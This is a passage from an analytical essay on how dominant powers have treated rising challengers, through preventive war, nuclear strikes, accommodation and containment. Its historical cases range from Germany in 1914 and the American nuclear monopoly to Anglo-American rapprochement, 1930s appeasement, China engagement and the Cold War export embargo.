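| France | Germany | 1929–39 | Attrition | Rising side |
| Britain | Germany | 1925–39 | Attrition | Rising side |
| Britain | United States | 1860–1914 | Attrition | Neither |
| Russia | Germany | 1870–90 | Attrition | Neither |

A plan for manoeuvre offers a declining state a quick victory with few losses, which makes war now more attractive. The plan can stop working if the rising state grows and fills the gaps in its defences, so the declining state may lose this advantage along with its relative strength. The plan also depends on surprise, so the declining state cannot reveal how strong it is, and the rising state concedes too little to prevent war. Lee's account thus combines Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem.

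All five declining powers with a plan for manoeuvre attacked. The theory did badly on the seven shifts under attrition, only two of which passed peacefully. Lee counts seven of the twelve cases as explained, compared with four for Copeland's theory and two for power transition theory. He estimates that guessing would get about three right.

The twelve cases are not all independent. The First World War supplies four of them and the Second World War another four, so the ten violent shifts come from only four wars. Germany in 1914 appears both as the declining side against Russia and as the rising side against France and Britain. Because Lee chose pairs that were already hostile, his rate of war is also weak evidence about rising powers in general, much like the rate from Allison's list.

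Who attacked is also sometimes a matter of interpretation, and Lebow interprets two of Lee's six preventive attacks differently. Lee counts the war of 1870 as a French attack on Prussia, but Lebow holds Prussia responsible because Bismarck goaded France into declaring war. Lee treats Japan in 1904 as a declining power attacking Russia, while Lebow treats it as a rising power that Russia had provoked.

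Britain's rows are the most useful for judging a hegemon, because Britain was the closest thing to one in this period. It was the declining side three times and did not attack in any of those cases. Of the six decliners that did attack, Lee considers only three (France in 1870, and Germany in 1914 and 1941) to have had marked military superiority. The others were weaker states taking a desperate chance.

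In his dissertation *Strategies of Prevention*, Walker (2008) studied three declining powers: Britain from 1816 to 1914, and Russia and the United States from 1816 to the 1990s. He concluded that they tended to prefer measures short of force. But his scale of "preventive action" runs from war down to giving in to the challenger's demands or doing nothing, so much of what he counts is not suppression.

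### Germany in 1914

In 1914 Russia was enlarging its army and modernizing its railways, and was due to finish by about 1917. The railways mattered as much as the soldiers because Germany planned to beat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which could work only if Russia mobilized slowly. Better Russian railways would have ruined this plan even if the German army had kept pace in every other respect, so the plan is a good example of Lee's perishable strategy.

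German leaders spoke about Russia in these terms. According to Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow, the army chief Helmuth von Moltke told him that spring that Russia would finish its arms buildup in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win. The diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, describes the chancellor that July brooding over Russia's growth as a worsening nightmare. Historians have questioned whether Riezler rewrote those entries later. But Bethmann conceded in 1918 that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive.

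But Germany had passed up a much better opportunity to attack Russia in 1905, when Japan had just defeated it and a revolution had left the tsar's government barely in control. A defender of the preventive explanation can reply that Russia's recovery was not yet visible, so Germany had less to prevent. That is a fair answer, but it means that fear of Russia was never enough to start a war without a suitable crisis and a forecast that Russia would grow stronger.

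Lebow gives another reason for doubt. He writes that Kaiser Wilhelm II saw the quarrel with Serbia as a duel in which he was the second to Austria's emperor. Austria then sent most of its forces south against Serbia, although the main danger was a Russian invasion from the north-east. Governments calculating how to stop Russia's rise would probably have deployed their troops differently. But Lebow's evidence is stronger for Vienna than for Berlin, where the general staff had been planning for war with Russia and France for years.

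Russia's behaviour is just as puzzling. It had strong reason to wait, yet it confronted Germany three years before it was ready. Levy raises the question but does not answer it. Russian leaders may have misjudged the balance of power, focused on a different part of it, or cared more about domestic politics. The historian Odd Arne Westad, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, describes some leaders who were content to threaten war and others who had begun to think that if war was unavoidable, it should come soon.

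Germany achieved its preventive aim. Russia collapsed in 1917, and in March 1918 its new Bolshevik government signed away enormous territory at Brest-Litovsk. But eight months later Germany had lost the war to Britain, France and the United States. Even if German leaders were right about the Russian danger, defeating one rising power did not make up for the coalition that the attempt had brought together. In Lebow's data, which cover a longer period, every dominant or established great power that started a war involving most of the great powers likewise lost it, often after expecting a short fight against a single opponent.

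### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy, while the Soviet Union, an increasingly hostile rival, was trying to build its own bomb. This is the closest historical case of a country having a large, temporary lead and choosing not to use it.

Several people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly, though none of them was in a position to order an attack. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic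 energy. He later denied having said so, then admitted it. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the American ambassador in London to force a showdown before the Soviets had the bomb.

The American nuclear lead was also smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee thought the attack would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. So the United States could have done terrible harm without removing the challenger, and its allies would have suffered the retaliation.

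An ultimatum might have avoided that, but only if the Soviet Union believed the threat and the United States could check compliance. The United States had already tried to bargain with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. This was close to the kind of deal Chadefaux describes, but the United States proposed to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to trust the dominant power to disarm, and it refused.

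American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. They tested one on 29 August 1949. If a serious attack required at least fifty bombs, the United States had only about a year in which it could have launched one before the Soviets had a bomb of their own.

Domestic politics also discouraged an attack. The United States had just demobilized most of its wartime forces. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought the public would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not be frightening enough. President Harry Truman's navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and Truman then said in a September 1950 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of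 dictators.

The political scientist Randall Schweller went further and argued that democracies do not fight preventive wars, especially against opponents of comparable strength. Levy considers this too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* classes the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, which suggests that expected losses restrained Truman at least as much as democracy did.

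The monopoly therefore shows that a dominant power can hold back while a hostile challenger acquires nuclear weapons. It does not show what a government would do if an attack were sure to work at almost no risk, because the United States never had that option. The later peace also does not prove that restraint was safe, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to nuclear war.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

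States have more often used force to stop a particular weapon than to stop a country's growth. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that both were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged.

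Hostility therefore strongly affects whether a growing capability becomes a target. Britain and France built nuclear weapons without anyone in Washington planning to bomb them. That fits premise 2, which depends on what the challenger would do with its power, better than the idea that dominant powers attack any new strength.

The best-studied case is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had supplied. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating. In a 2005 article, *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Dan Reiter disputed the claim, repeated for years, that the raid proved a limited strike can work. He argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching, so destroying it delayed Iraq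 very little.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi sources that before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a nuclear weapon without a firm decision or much organization. Afterwards Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret uranium enrichment effort that was harder for outsiders to find. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The war and the inspections that followed ended the weapons programme.

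A defender of the raid can say that Saddam might have made the same decision anyway, and would then have had a reactor too. Nobody can rule this out. But in the terms used earlier, Israel wanted to lower the danger from q to r, and the evidence suggests that after a short dip r may have ended up higher than q.

Israel's strike on Syria in September 2007 turned out differently. It destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria did not retaliate, and no one has shown that it rebuilt. It had relied heavily on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war, so its programme was unusually hard to replace. American officials debated bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 but decided against it, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. North Korea could have responded to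 an attack by shelling Seoul, and Lee thinks the United States has held back because it expects a war of attrition in Korea.

Iran had a larger and more dispersed programme than either Iraq or Syria. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early report that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in early July that the delay was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

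Those estimates partly measured different things, since a country can restart some centrifuges long before it can rebuild an industry. They also left out the most worrying unknown, which was the location of Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was. A strike that damages the plants but ends inspection may therefore slow the programme while making it more frightening. Debs and Monteiro's work on hidden arming suggests that this makes it more tempting to attack again on weak evidence.

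The length of the delay largely determines what such a policy costs. Suppose each strike costs 1, and the attacker's discount factor is again 0.9, this time per year. If the target takes n years to recover, and the attacker strikes again every time, the whole series costs

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^{\,n}}$$

This comes to about 1.5 with a ten-year recovery and about 5.3 with a two-year recovery. The second figure is still too low if the target responds to each raid by digging deeper.

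### Challengers that never appear

This evidence covers only challengers that became visible. Some governments never try to rise, or give up early, because they expect the dominant power to stop them. These cases seldom leave a record that researchers could count.

A low rate of attack can mean that dominant powers tolerate challengers, or that their threats work so well that they rarely have to act on them. Suppose twenty governments want to build a weapon that the hegemon will not tolerate. If all of them believe that it will attack, none starts building, and a researcher later counts no attacks. If five of them doubt it and start building, the hegemon bombs them and the researcher counts five attacks, even though the hegemon's policy was the same in both cases.

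Dominant powers can also stop a challenger without war. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to abandon work towards nuclear weapons. Both efforts succeeded in suppressing a specific capability, but neither appears in a list of wars. The wars since 1648 are therefore much better evidence about preventive attack than about suppression in general.

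The gap also affects the other side of the argument, because advocates of suppression cannot count every century without a rising challenger as a success for deterrence. Many countries fail to rise for domestic reasons, as China did for decades under its own economic policies. To distinguish these cases from deterrence, a researcher would need to know what governments wanted to do and why they decided against it. Fuhrmann and Kreps provide part of this information by including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. Nobody has compiled a matching list of the programmes and ambitions that potential challengers dropped because they feared an attack, and those governments would have had good reason not to record such decisions.

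## Accommodation: conceding ground to a rising power

A record of attacks doesn't show how dominant powers treated the challengers they never attacked. Britain, for example, gave way to the rising United States in one dispute after another between 1895 and 1903, and the two countries have not come close to war since.

According to an E-International Relations review of his 2016 book, the political scientist T.V. Paul sorts accommodation into four kinds, which are ideological, territorial, economic and institutional. Giving a rising power more votes in a world body is an example of institutional accommodation. Full accommodation means treating the rising power as a peer on both security and economic questions, and partial accommodation stops short of that.

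Appeasement is a narrower term than accommodation. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, defines it as making unilateral concessions in the hope of avoiding conflict, whereas accommodation can also be a trade in which the challenger gives something in return. The word has been an insult since 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. People seldom use it for policies that worked, but Britain's successful concessions to the United States also fit Treisman's definition.

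In *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (2024), MacDonald and Parent define retrenchment, one of Gilpin's options for a declining hegemon, as "the purposeful reduction of foreign policy costs". A dominant power can retrench without conceding anything to its challenger, for instance by asking an ally to garrison a base.

A dominant power may also do nothing about a rising one. Treistman's dissertation *The Preemptive Paradox* (2017) argues that great powers seldom resist a rising state because their existing rivals can hurt them sooner. Britain and France, for example, let Prussia rise in the mid-eighteenth century while they concentrated on each other. Such cases show that a dominant power may not feel threatened by a rising one, but they are little evidence on premise 4 of the case for suppression, which concerns whether a less drastic measure would protect a dominant power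 that does feel threatened.

### Great powers that lost rank

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent disputed the belief that a declining power has few options short of preventive war. They ranked the great powers since 1870 by share of economic output and found eighteen cases in which one lost a place in the ranking for at least five years.

*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the researchers' own summary of the study for the Belfer Center, reports that between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen declining powers retrenched. Six of the fifteen regained their old rank, while none of the powers that did not retrench did. War broke out close to the time of the change in rank in one to four of the eighteen cases, or 6 to 22 per cent. Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute, and those in steep decline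 signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average. Retrenchment was often mild, however. Over five years, military spending still rose by 2.2 per cent in declining states, compared with 8.4 per cent in the others.

MacDonald and Parent find a rate of war far below Allison's 75 per cent mainly because they counted every lasting change in economic rank, whether or not anybody felt threatened by it. Their figure is a better guide to what usually happens when great powers change rank, but it is not a good estimate of the danger from a challenger that is already hostile.

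The finding about recovery is weaker than it sounds. If fifteen states retrenched, only three did not. Had the six recoveries fallen at random among the eighteen, the chance that all six would land among the retrenchers would be

$$\binom{15}{6} \Big/ \binom{18}{6} = \frac{5{,}005}{18{,}564} \approx 27\%$$

A government competent enough to cut its commitments may also be competent enough to revive its economy, so retrenchment may not be the only cause of a recovery that follows it.

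The book version, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), covers sixteen cases. Defense One's review, *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018), points out that Britain is the declining power in six of them and Germany the rising power in eight. The results may therefore describe how Britain handled decline more than how great powers generally do. The reviewer also thinks that losing first place matters far more than slipping from third to fifth, because only the leader sets the rules.

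MacDonald and Parent's later work partly supports that second objection. They list four conditions that favour retrenchment: capable allies, commitments that do not depend on each other, defences that are hard to overrun, and a low initial rank. Every great power with three or four of these retrenched, compared with 44 to 67 per cent of those with two or fewer. Evidence from middling powers may overstate how readily a hegemon will adjust, because a hegemon can delay longer than a low-ranked power, which has to respond quickly or drop out of the great powers.

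Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects to MacDonald and Parent measuring decline by economic output alone. By that measure, neither the United States nor China has ever declined, even though tens of millions of people starved during China's Great Leap Forward. China became more aggressive in those years and attacked India, but after the Cultural Revolution it sought an understanding with Washington. MacDonald and Parent reply that their measure is at least objective and works across countries and periods. Zelikow agrees with their overall argument and thinks a larger set of cases would support it.

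His most worrying example is Russia, where retrenchment worked. After its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, Russia pulled back in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its finances. By about 1912 its national income was 97 per cent of Britain's. Russian leaders then felt strong enough to stand firm in the next Balkan crisis, and Russia's recovery frightened German leaders in 1914. Retrenchment may restore a declining power and so turn it into a rising challenger to another state.

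### Britain and the United States, 1895–1914

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s, but the political test came in 1895, when President Grover Cleveland's government insisted that Britain accept arbitration of its dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, at first ignored the demand. Congress backed Cleveland unanimously, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. In January 1896 Salisbury told his finance minister that war with America in the not distant future had become "something more than a possibility".

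Britain accepted arbitration, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land. Britain had conceded that the United States had a right to a say in the hemisphere's affairs, but it lost little territory. The treaty over the Central American canal followed in 1901. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan boundary sided with the Americans, mostly at Canada's expense. The historian Anne Orde, whom the Belfer Center quotes, calls all this "a series of concessions for which the United States made no return". The Admiralty also quietly left the American fleet out of its rule that the Royal Navy must match the next two largest navies combined.

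One explanation for Britain's concessions is geography. Britain's empire depended on India, and Treistman argues that London feared Russia's advance through Central Asia far more than anything the United States might do across an ocean. Salisbury was surprised that the Americans pressed so hard over a matter as small as the Venezuelan border. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* notes that the American victories in the disputes over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska caused little resentment in Britain.

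The German threat explains the later concessions better than the first. Germany passed its first big navy law in 1898, two years after Britain gave way over Venezuela. In 1901 Lord Selborne, the head of the Admiralty, wrote that he "would never quarrel with the United States if I could possibly avoid it". By 1902 he was convinced that Germany was building its fleet for war with Britain.

The third explanation is that the two countries had become alike. Kori Schake, who wrote a book on the transition, planned to compare several peaceful changes of hegemon but found only this one. In the Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage* (2018), a transcript of a talk, she argues that Britain faced three rising powers at once, Japan, Germany and the United States, and that a "sense of sameness" made the United States look like the safe choice. According to a review in Providence (2019), she argues that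 the two countries converged as the United States became more of an empire and Britain more of a democracy. During the Venezuelan crisis, some 350 members of Parliament signed an open letter calling for arbitration of any future dispute.

Britain's similarity to the United States cannot fully explain its concessions, because Britain soon also allied with Japan and settled its disputes with France and with tsarist Russia, which was not a democracy. But both sides made concessions in those agreements, whereas the Americans gave almost nothing in return. Strategic need probably explains why Britain wanted fewer enemies, and a sense of kinship may explain why it accepted such lopsided terms from the United States.

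By then Britain also had no good alternative. In 1904 the navy's professional head advised that Britain could not escape "an overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, so preparing for one was a waste of time. Salisbury thought Britain had missed its chance to hold America down during the American civil war of 1861–65, when intervening for the South could have split the country and reduced its power "to manageable proportions". According to Schake, Lord Palmerston, then prime minister, held back partly because Washington might have used the North's many Irish and Scottish immigrants to stir up trouble in Britain.

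Fearon's prediction that a risen power will bargain harder came true. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States made Britain accept equality in battleships, and Schake says that Britain was the only major participant to get no special allowance for its needs. A Times Higher Education review of her book, *Safe Passage*, says the process ended in the destruction of British interests. But Britain had to accept worse terms, not an invasion, and American loans and troops had already helped it defeat Germany. If Britain had broken up the United States in 1862, it would have had no such ally in 1917. Palmerston could not have known that, so it is better evidence that his policy turned out well than that his judgement was good.

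### Britain, France and Germany in the 1930s

Defense Priorities' *Accommodation* (2026), a think-tank paper in favour of the strategy, treats the appeasement of Nazi Germany as the classic case that opponents of accommodation bring up. When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, Britain and France together spent twice as much on defence as Germany. By 1937 Germany was spending twice as much as both of them. It remilitarized the Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and took the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, after the Munich conference that September. In March 1939 it occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and war over Poland followed six months later.

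On the traditional account, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler only wanted to undo the unfair parts of the peace of 1919. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in a 2008 article, *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, that British leaders understood the danger. In their view, the government thought that the balance of power had tipped towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would tip it back by the end of the decade, so it made concessions to postpone a war it expected to have to fight.

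If Ripsman and Levy are right, the 1930s are a poor test of whether concessions can satisfy a challenger, since the British government did not expect them to. The policy should then be judged by the effects of the delay, which helped Britain's air defences but hurt France, its main ally. Britain gained a radar network and modern fighters, which it badly needed in 1940. Germany also used the time to rearm. It built 5,235 military aircraft in 1938, compared with 368 in 1933, and its army grew from 39 divisions in 1936 to 103 in 1939. It also took over the Czech arms industry, and Czech-built tanks took part in the invasion of France.

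Chamberlain may have wanted time and hoped he would not need it. After Germany occupied Prague, he publicly asked whether this was a step towards dominating the world by force, which suggests that his estimate of Hitler's aims had changed.

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell, 2014) models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's aims are limited. The declining state would rather give way than fight if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it would rather fight, and sooner rather than later, because it is losing strength.

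Some invented numbers show how such a state can make one concession after another. Suppose war would mean a loss of 30 if it came at the first demand, 45 at the second and 60 at the third, and that each concession loses 10. The government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the challenger's aims are unlimited, in which case it will make all three demands. A challenger with limited aims has a 30 per cent chance of making a second demand and never makes a third. If a second demand arrives, the chance of unlimited aims rises to

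$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 45\%$$

Conceding again then has an expected loss of about 10 + 0.45 × 60 = 37, which is still better than 45. At the start, the expected loss from the whole policy is about 26, against 30 for fighting at once. Giving way twice is therefore better on average, but one time in five it ends in war at the worst moment, with a total loss of 80. A disaster like that of 1939 does not by itself prove that the earlier concessions were irrational. But if the government had initially put the chance of unlimited aims at 40 per cent, it should have fought at the first demand.

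### Choosing which challenger to appease

The usual objection to appeasement is that it invites more demands. Economists worked out the logic in 1982 for a chain of shops that faces a possible competitor in every town. The chain may fight the first competitor at a loss to deter the others. By this reasoning, a hegemon that gives way once would look weak to everyone.

Treisman argues that fighting one challenger uses up forces needed to deter others. Suppose a dominant power has 8 units of force and needs 6 to deter a dangerous neighbour. A distant challenger demands something worth 2, and refusing would mean a war that uses up 3 units. The dominant power would win but have only 5 units left, too few to deter the neighbour from seizing something worth 20, so it is better off conceding the 2.

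The concession also need not damage the dominant power's reputation. Treisman argues that if even a very determined government would give way in that position, observers learn nothing about the dominant power's resolve when it concedes. In his models, a reputation for toughness can deter challengers under some conditions, but when fighting is very destructive, or the stakes are high or low, every stable outcome involves appeasement.

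Treisman argues that appeasing a secondary rival saves strength for the main one. This fits Britain's treatment of the United States very closely, but not its treatment of Germany in the 1930s. Britain also faced Italy in the Mediterranean and Japan in East Asia at the time, but Germany was its main rival. The argument also gives a hegemon no reason to concede to a single overwhelming challenger, because the hegemon has no other rival to save its strength for.

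### What predicts accommodation

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein explains whether a dominant power accommodates a rising one by how far ahead each side looks. A rising power's long-term aims are uncertain, while cooperating with it brings gains now, so leaders concerned mostly with the present tend to cooperate and put off deciding whether to oppose it. Conflict becomes more likely when they start to look further ahead, or when the rising power becomes impatient. Bismarck's Germany was patient after 1871, and its neighbours mostly tolerated its growth until Wilhelm II demanded a world role.

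Edelstein's account suggests that some accommodation is just procrastination. An advocate of suppression would call this delay a mistake, since a challenger is easiest to stop while its aims are still unclear. But that is also when a government is most likely to attack a country that would never have harmed it.

In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), Stacie Goddard argues that established powers give way when a rising power justifies its claims by principles they already accept, and resist when it does not. Hitler claimed the Sudetenland in the name of self-determination for Germans, a principle Britain and France had endorsed in 1919. He could not use it to justify occupying Prague, and British policy turned against him within weeks. A challenger can profess a principle it does not hold, so it is dangerous to rely on such justifications. They can still be informative when the challenger takes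 something that its stated principle does not cover.

A dominant power that concedes also has to consider how the rising state will treat it afterwards. In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), Joshua Shifrinson predicts this from whether the rising state might need the declining one as an ally and whether the declining state can still defend itself. Larson's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, which introduces a set of reviews of the book, describes the four resulting strategies.

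| | Declining state still militarily strong | Declining state militarily weak |
|---|---|---|
| Useful as an ally | Bolstering: limited help | Strengthening: determined help |
| Not useful as an ally | Weakening: gradual pressure | Relegation: a quick push out of the great powers |

Shifrinson thinks the United States moved from weakening the Soviet Union to relegating it once the Berlin Wall fell and the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed. Larson doubts this, citing Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both worked in the White House at the time and recall that President George H.W. Bush wanted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to succeed. She also doubts that Stalin tried to prop up Britain in 1945–46, because he was demanding a share of Italy's former colonies in the Mediterranean, where Britain had long been dominant. More generally, she objects that a rising state's behaviour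 often fits more than one of the four categories.

If Shifrinson is broadly right, however, a hegemon should be wary of conceding so much that it can no longer defend itself, especially when there are only two great powers and the challenger has little use for it as an ally. Jeffrey Taliaferro, another reviewer, warns that pushing the Soviet Union out of the ranks of the great powers could not ensure that Russia would remain weak. He traces Russia's later interference in Ukraine and in Western elections to resentment over how the Cold War ended.

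### American engagement with China

From President Richard Nixon's visit in 1972 until about 2017, the United States mostly helped China grow. It opened its market, universities and capital to China and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about an eighth the size of America's in 2001, about three-quarters in 2021 and under two-thirds by 2024, according to the World Bank. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's economy overtook America's in the mid-2010s.

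The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021) that American engagement with China may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history, and that no other great power had so actively helped a rival to catch up. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both later served in the Biden administration, wrote in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that American hopes of making China more open and cooperative had failed. On this view, engagement relied on something like Ikenberry's binding institutions, and China took the benefits without accepting the limits.

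On the other reading, engagement achieved its main purpose in the 1970s, which was to gain a partner against the Soviet Union. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China, argued in 2019 that critics exaggerate how much American governments expected trade to make China democratic. China also joined the main treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and American consumers and companies gained from cheaper goods. But some American workers suffered badly. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated at least two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011.

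The two sides disagree most about what would have happened otherwise. China was already growing by about 10 per cent a year in the 1990s, after its own reforms, and Europe and Japan would probably have kept trading with it. But even a moderate slowdown might have made a large difference. Between 2001 and 2021 China's economy grew about nine percentage points a year faster than America's. If American restrictions had reduced that gap by a quarter, China would have reached about 48 per cent of American output by 2021 instead of 75. Nobody knows whether a quarter is realistic. The restrictions would also have reduced America's growth and given China an earlier reason for hostility.

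Engagement is therefore harder to judge than the British case. It did not satisfy China or keep it weak, and the United States now restricts exports of advanced chips to slow it down. Engagement also brought almost half a century without a war between the two countries, though a critic can reasonably say the most dangerous years are still to come.

Proposals to accommodate China further mostly concern its neighbourhood. Defense Priorities argues that the issues in dispute with China and Russia are vital to those countries but of limited importance to the United States, and that neither country is likely to want much more. If so, American threats over these issues will be hard to believe and concessions will be fairly safe. But British leaders wrongly believed that Germany's aims were similarly limited. Paul (2017), in *Global Peaceful Change*, uses the example of the South China Sea to warn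 that refusing ever to appease leaves only war, though he also points to institutions and shared norms as ways to resist without fighting. Schake doubts that a transition would be peaceful, because she thinks China and the United States lack the similarities that helped Britain and the United States compromise.

### Where concessions have kept the peace

The safety of a concession depends largely on whether it makes the challenger stronger. The Finns feared that the islands Stalin wanted would do so, and Fearon later modelled this problem for territory in general. In the earlier bargaining example, the whole stake was worth 10, so each percentage point in the odds of winning a war was worth 0.1. If the dominant power concedes something worth 0.5 and its odds also fall by 10 points, it loses 1.5 in total. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so losing it left the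 rest of the country almost indefensible. Britain's concession on the Alaskan boundary did not change its balance of power with the United States in this way. Concessions of status, such as accepting arbitration, are safer still.

Accommodation also requires the challenger's aims to be limited, and the dominant power seldom knows in advance whether they are. It can learn something by conceding a little and watching what follows, provided it could recover from misjudging the challenger. Britain could be fairly relaxed about American aims because the Americans were far away and showed no interest in conquering Britain. France had less room for error in 1938 because Germany was on its border.

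Finally, it helps if the dominant power can still refuse the challenger's demands. In 1845 President James Polk claimed all of the Oregon country, which Britain and the United States had governed jointly. According to Schake, he backed down only when Britain began marching soldiers west and assembling a fleet to bombard American cities on the east coast. The two governments divided the territory in 1846, and the United States got the Pacific harbours it most wanted. By the time Britain gave way over Alaska, it could no longer make such a threat, and it depended on American goodwill.

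## Containment: limiting a challenger without war

A dominant power that does not want to fight a challenger, and cannot safely give it what it wants, can try containment. The word covers two policies. The dominant power can contain the challenger's influence by defending other states, so that the challenger cannot conquer or intimidate them. It can also practise denial, slowing the challenger's growth by withholding goods, money or technology. Only denial counts as suppression. Governments often do both at once, so it is easy to credit an embargo with what an alliance achieved.

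### The Soviet Union and the Western embargo

The American diplomat George Kennan made "containment" the name of a policy with his 1947 article *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*. He was mainly concerned with influence, and he wanted the United States to resist Soviet expansion firmly and for as long as necessary. He believed that the Soviet system was weaker than it looked and would eventually break up or mellow if it could not expand. American pressure could add to the strain, but Kennan thought the weaknesses were already there.

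Containment largely succeeded in limiting Soviet influence in Europe. The Soviet Union never attacked a member of NATO, although it may never have intended to. But the United States spent about 5 to 14 per cent of its national output a year on its military during the Cold War. Containment also involved wars in Korea and Vietnam, which killed about 95,000 Americans and millions of Koreans and Vietnamese, although the two superpowers did not fight each other openly.

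To deny the Soviet bloc strategic goods, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It operated without a treaty. Officials from the member states met in Paris and agreed on lists of arms, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses. A government whose company wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the other members for an exception, which any of them could veto.

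The members disagreed about what the embargo was for. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of real military value. The United States at first wanted economic warfare, and Congress threatened to cut off aid to allies that traded too freely. Western European governments wanted to revive their trade with the East, and in 1954 they won sharp cuts to the lists of restricted goods. So for most of the Cold War, CoCom's members were not jointly trying to stop Soviet growth.

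The timing also makes it unlikely that the embargo was the main cause of the Soviet decline. By Webb and Krasner's figures, the Soviet economy gained on America's between 1951 and 1970, a period that includes the tightest Western controls. By 1984 it had lost a little of that ground, even though trade with the West had grown during the détente of the 1970s. These estimates probably overstate Soviet performance, but the pattern would reverse only if the Soviet Union had been doing much worse in the 1950s than anyone thinks.

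William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), attributed the Soviet slowdown mainly to diminishing returns. Planners kept adding machinery, but it was a poor substitute for the extra workers they no longer had. Easterly and Fischer also found tentative evidence that military spending contributed. If so, containment did some economic damage through the arms race, even if the embargo did little.

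An advocate of denial could reply that the embargo mattered more once growth depended on electronics instead of steel. The best evidence is computers. In the late 1960s Soviet planners abandoned many of their own designs to copy IBM's System/360, and Soviet machines stayed years behind. But the planners chose to copy, and central planning gave factory managers little reason to experiment. The Soviet Union also stole or secretly bought much of what it could not import legally. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales were an embarrassing failure for CoCom, but they also suggest that Soviet industry could not easily make such equipment itself.

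Denial is hard to sustain without allies. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy defied him, and he lifted the sanctions within months.

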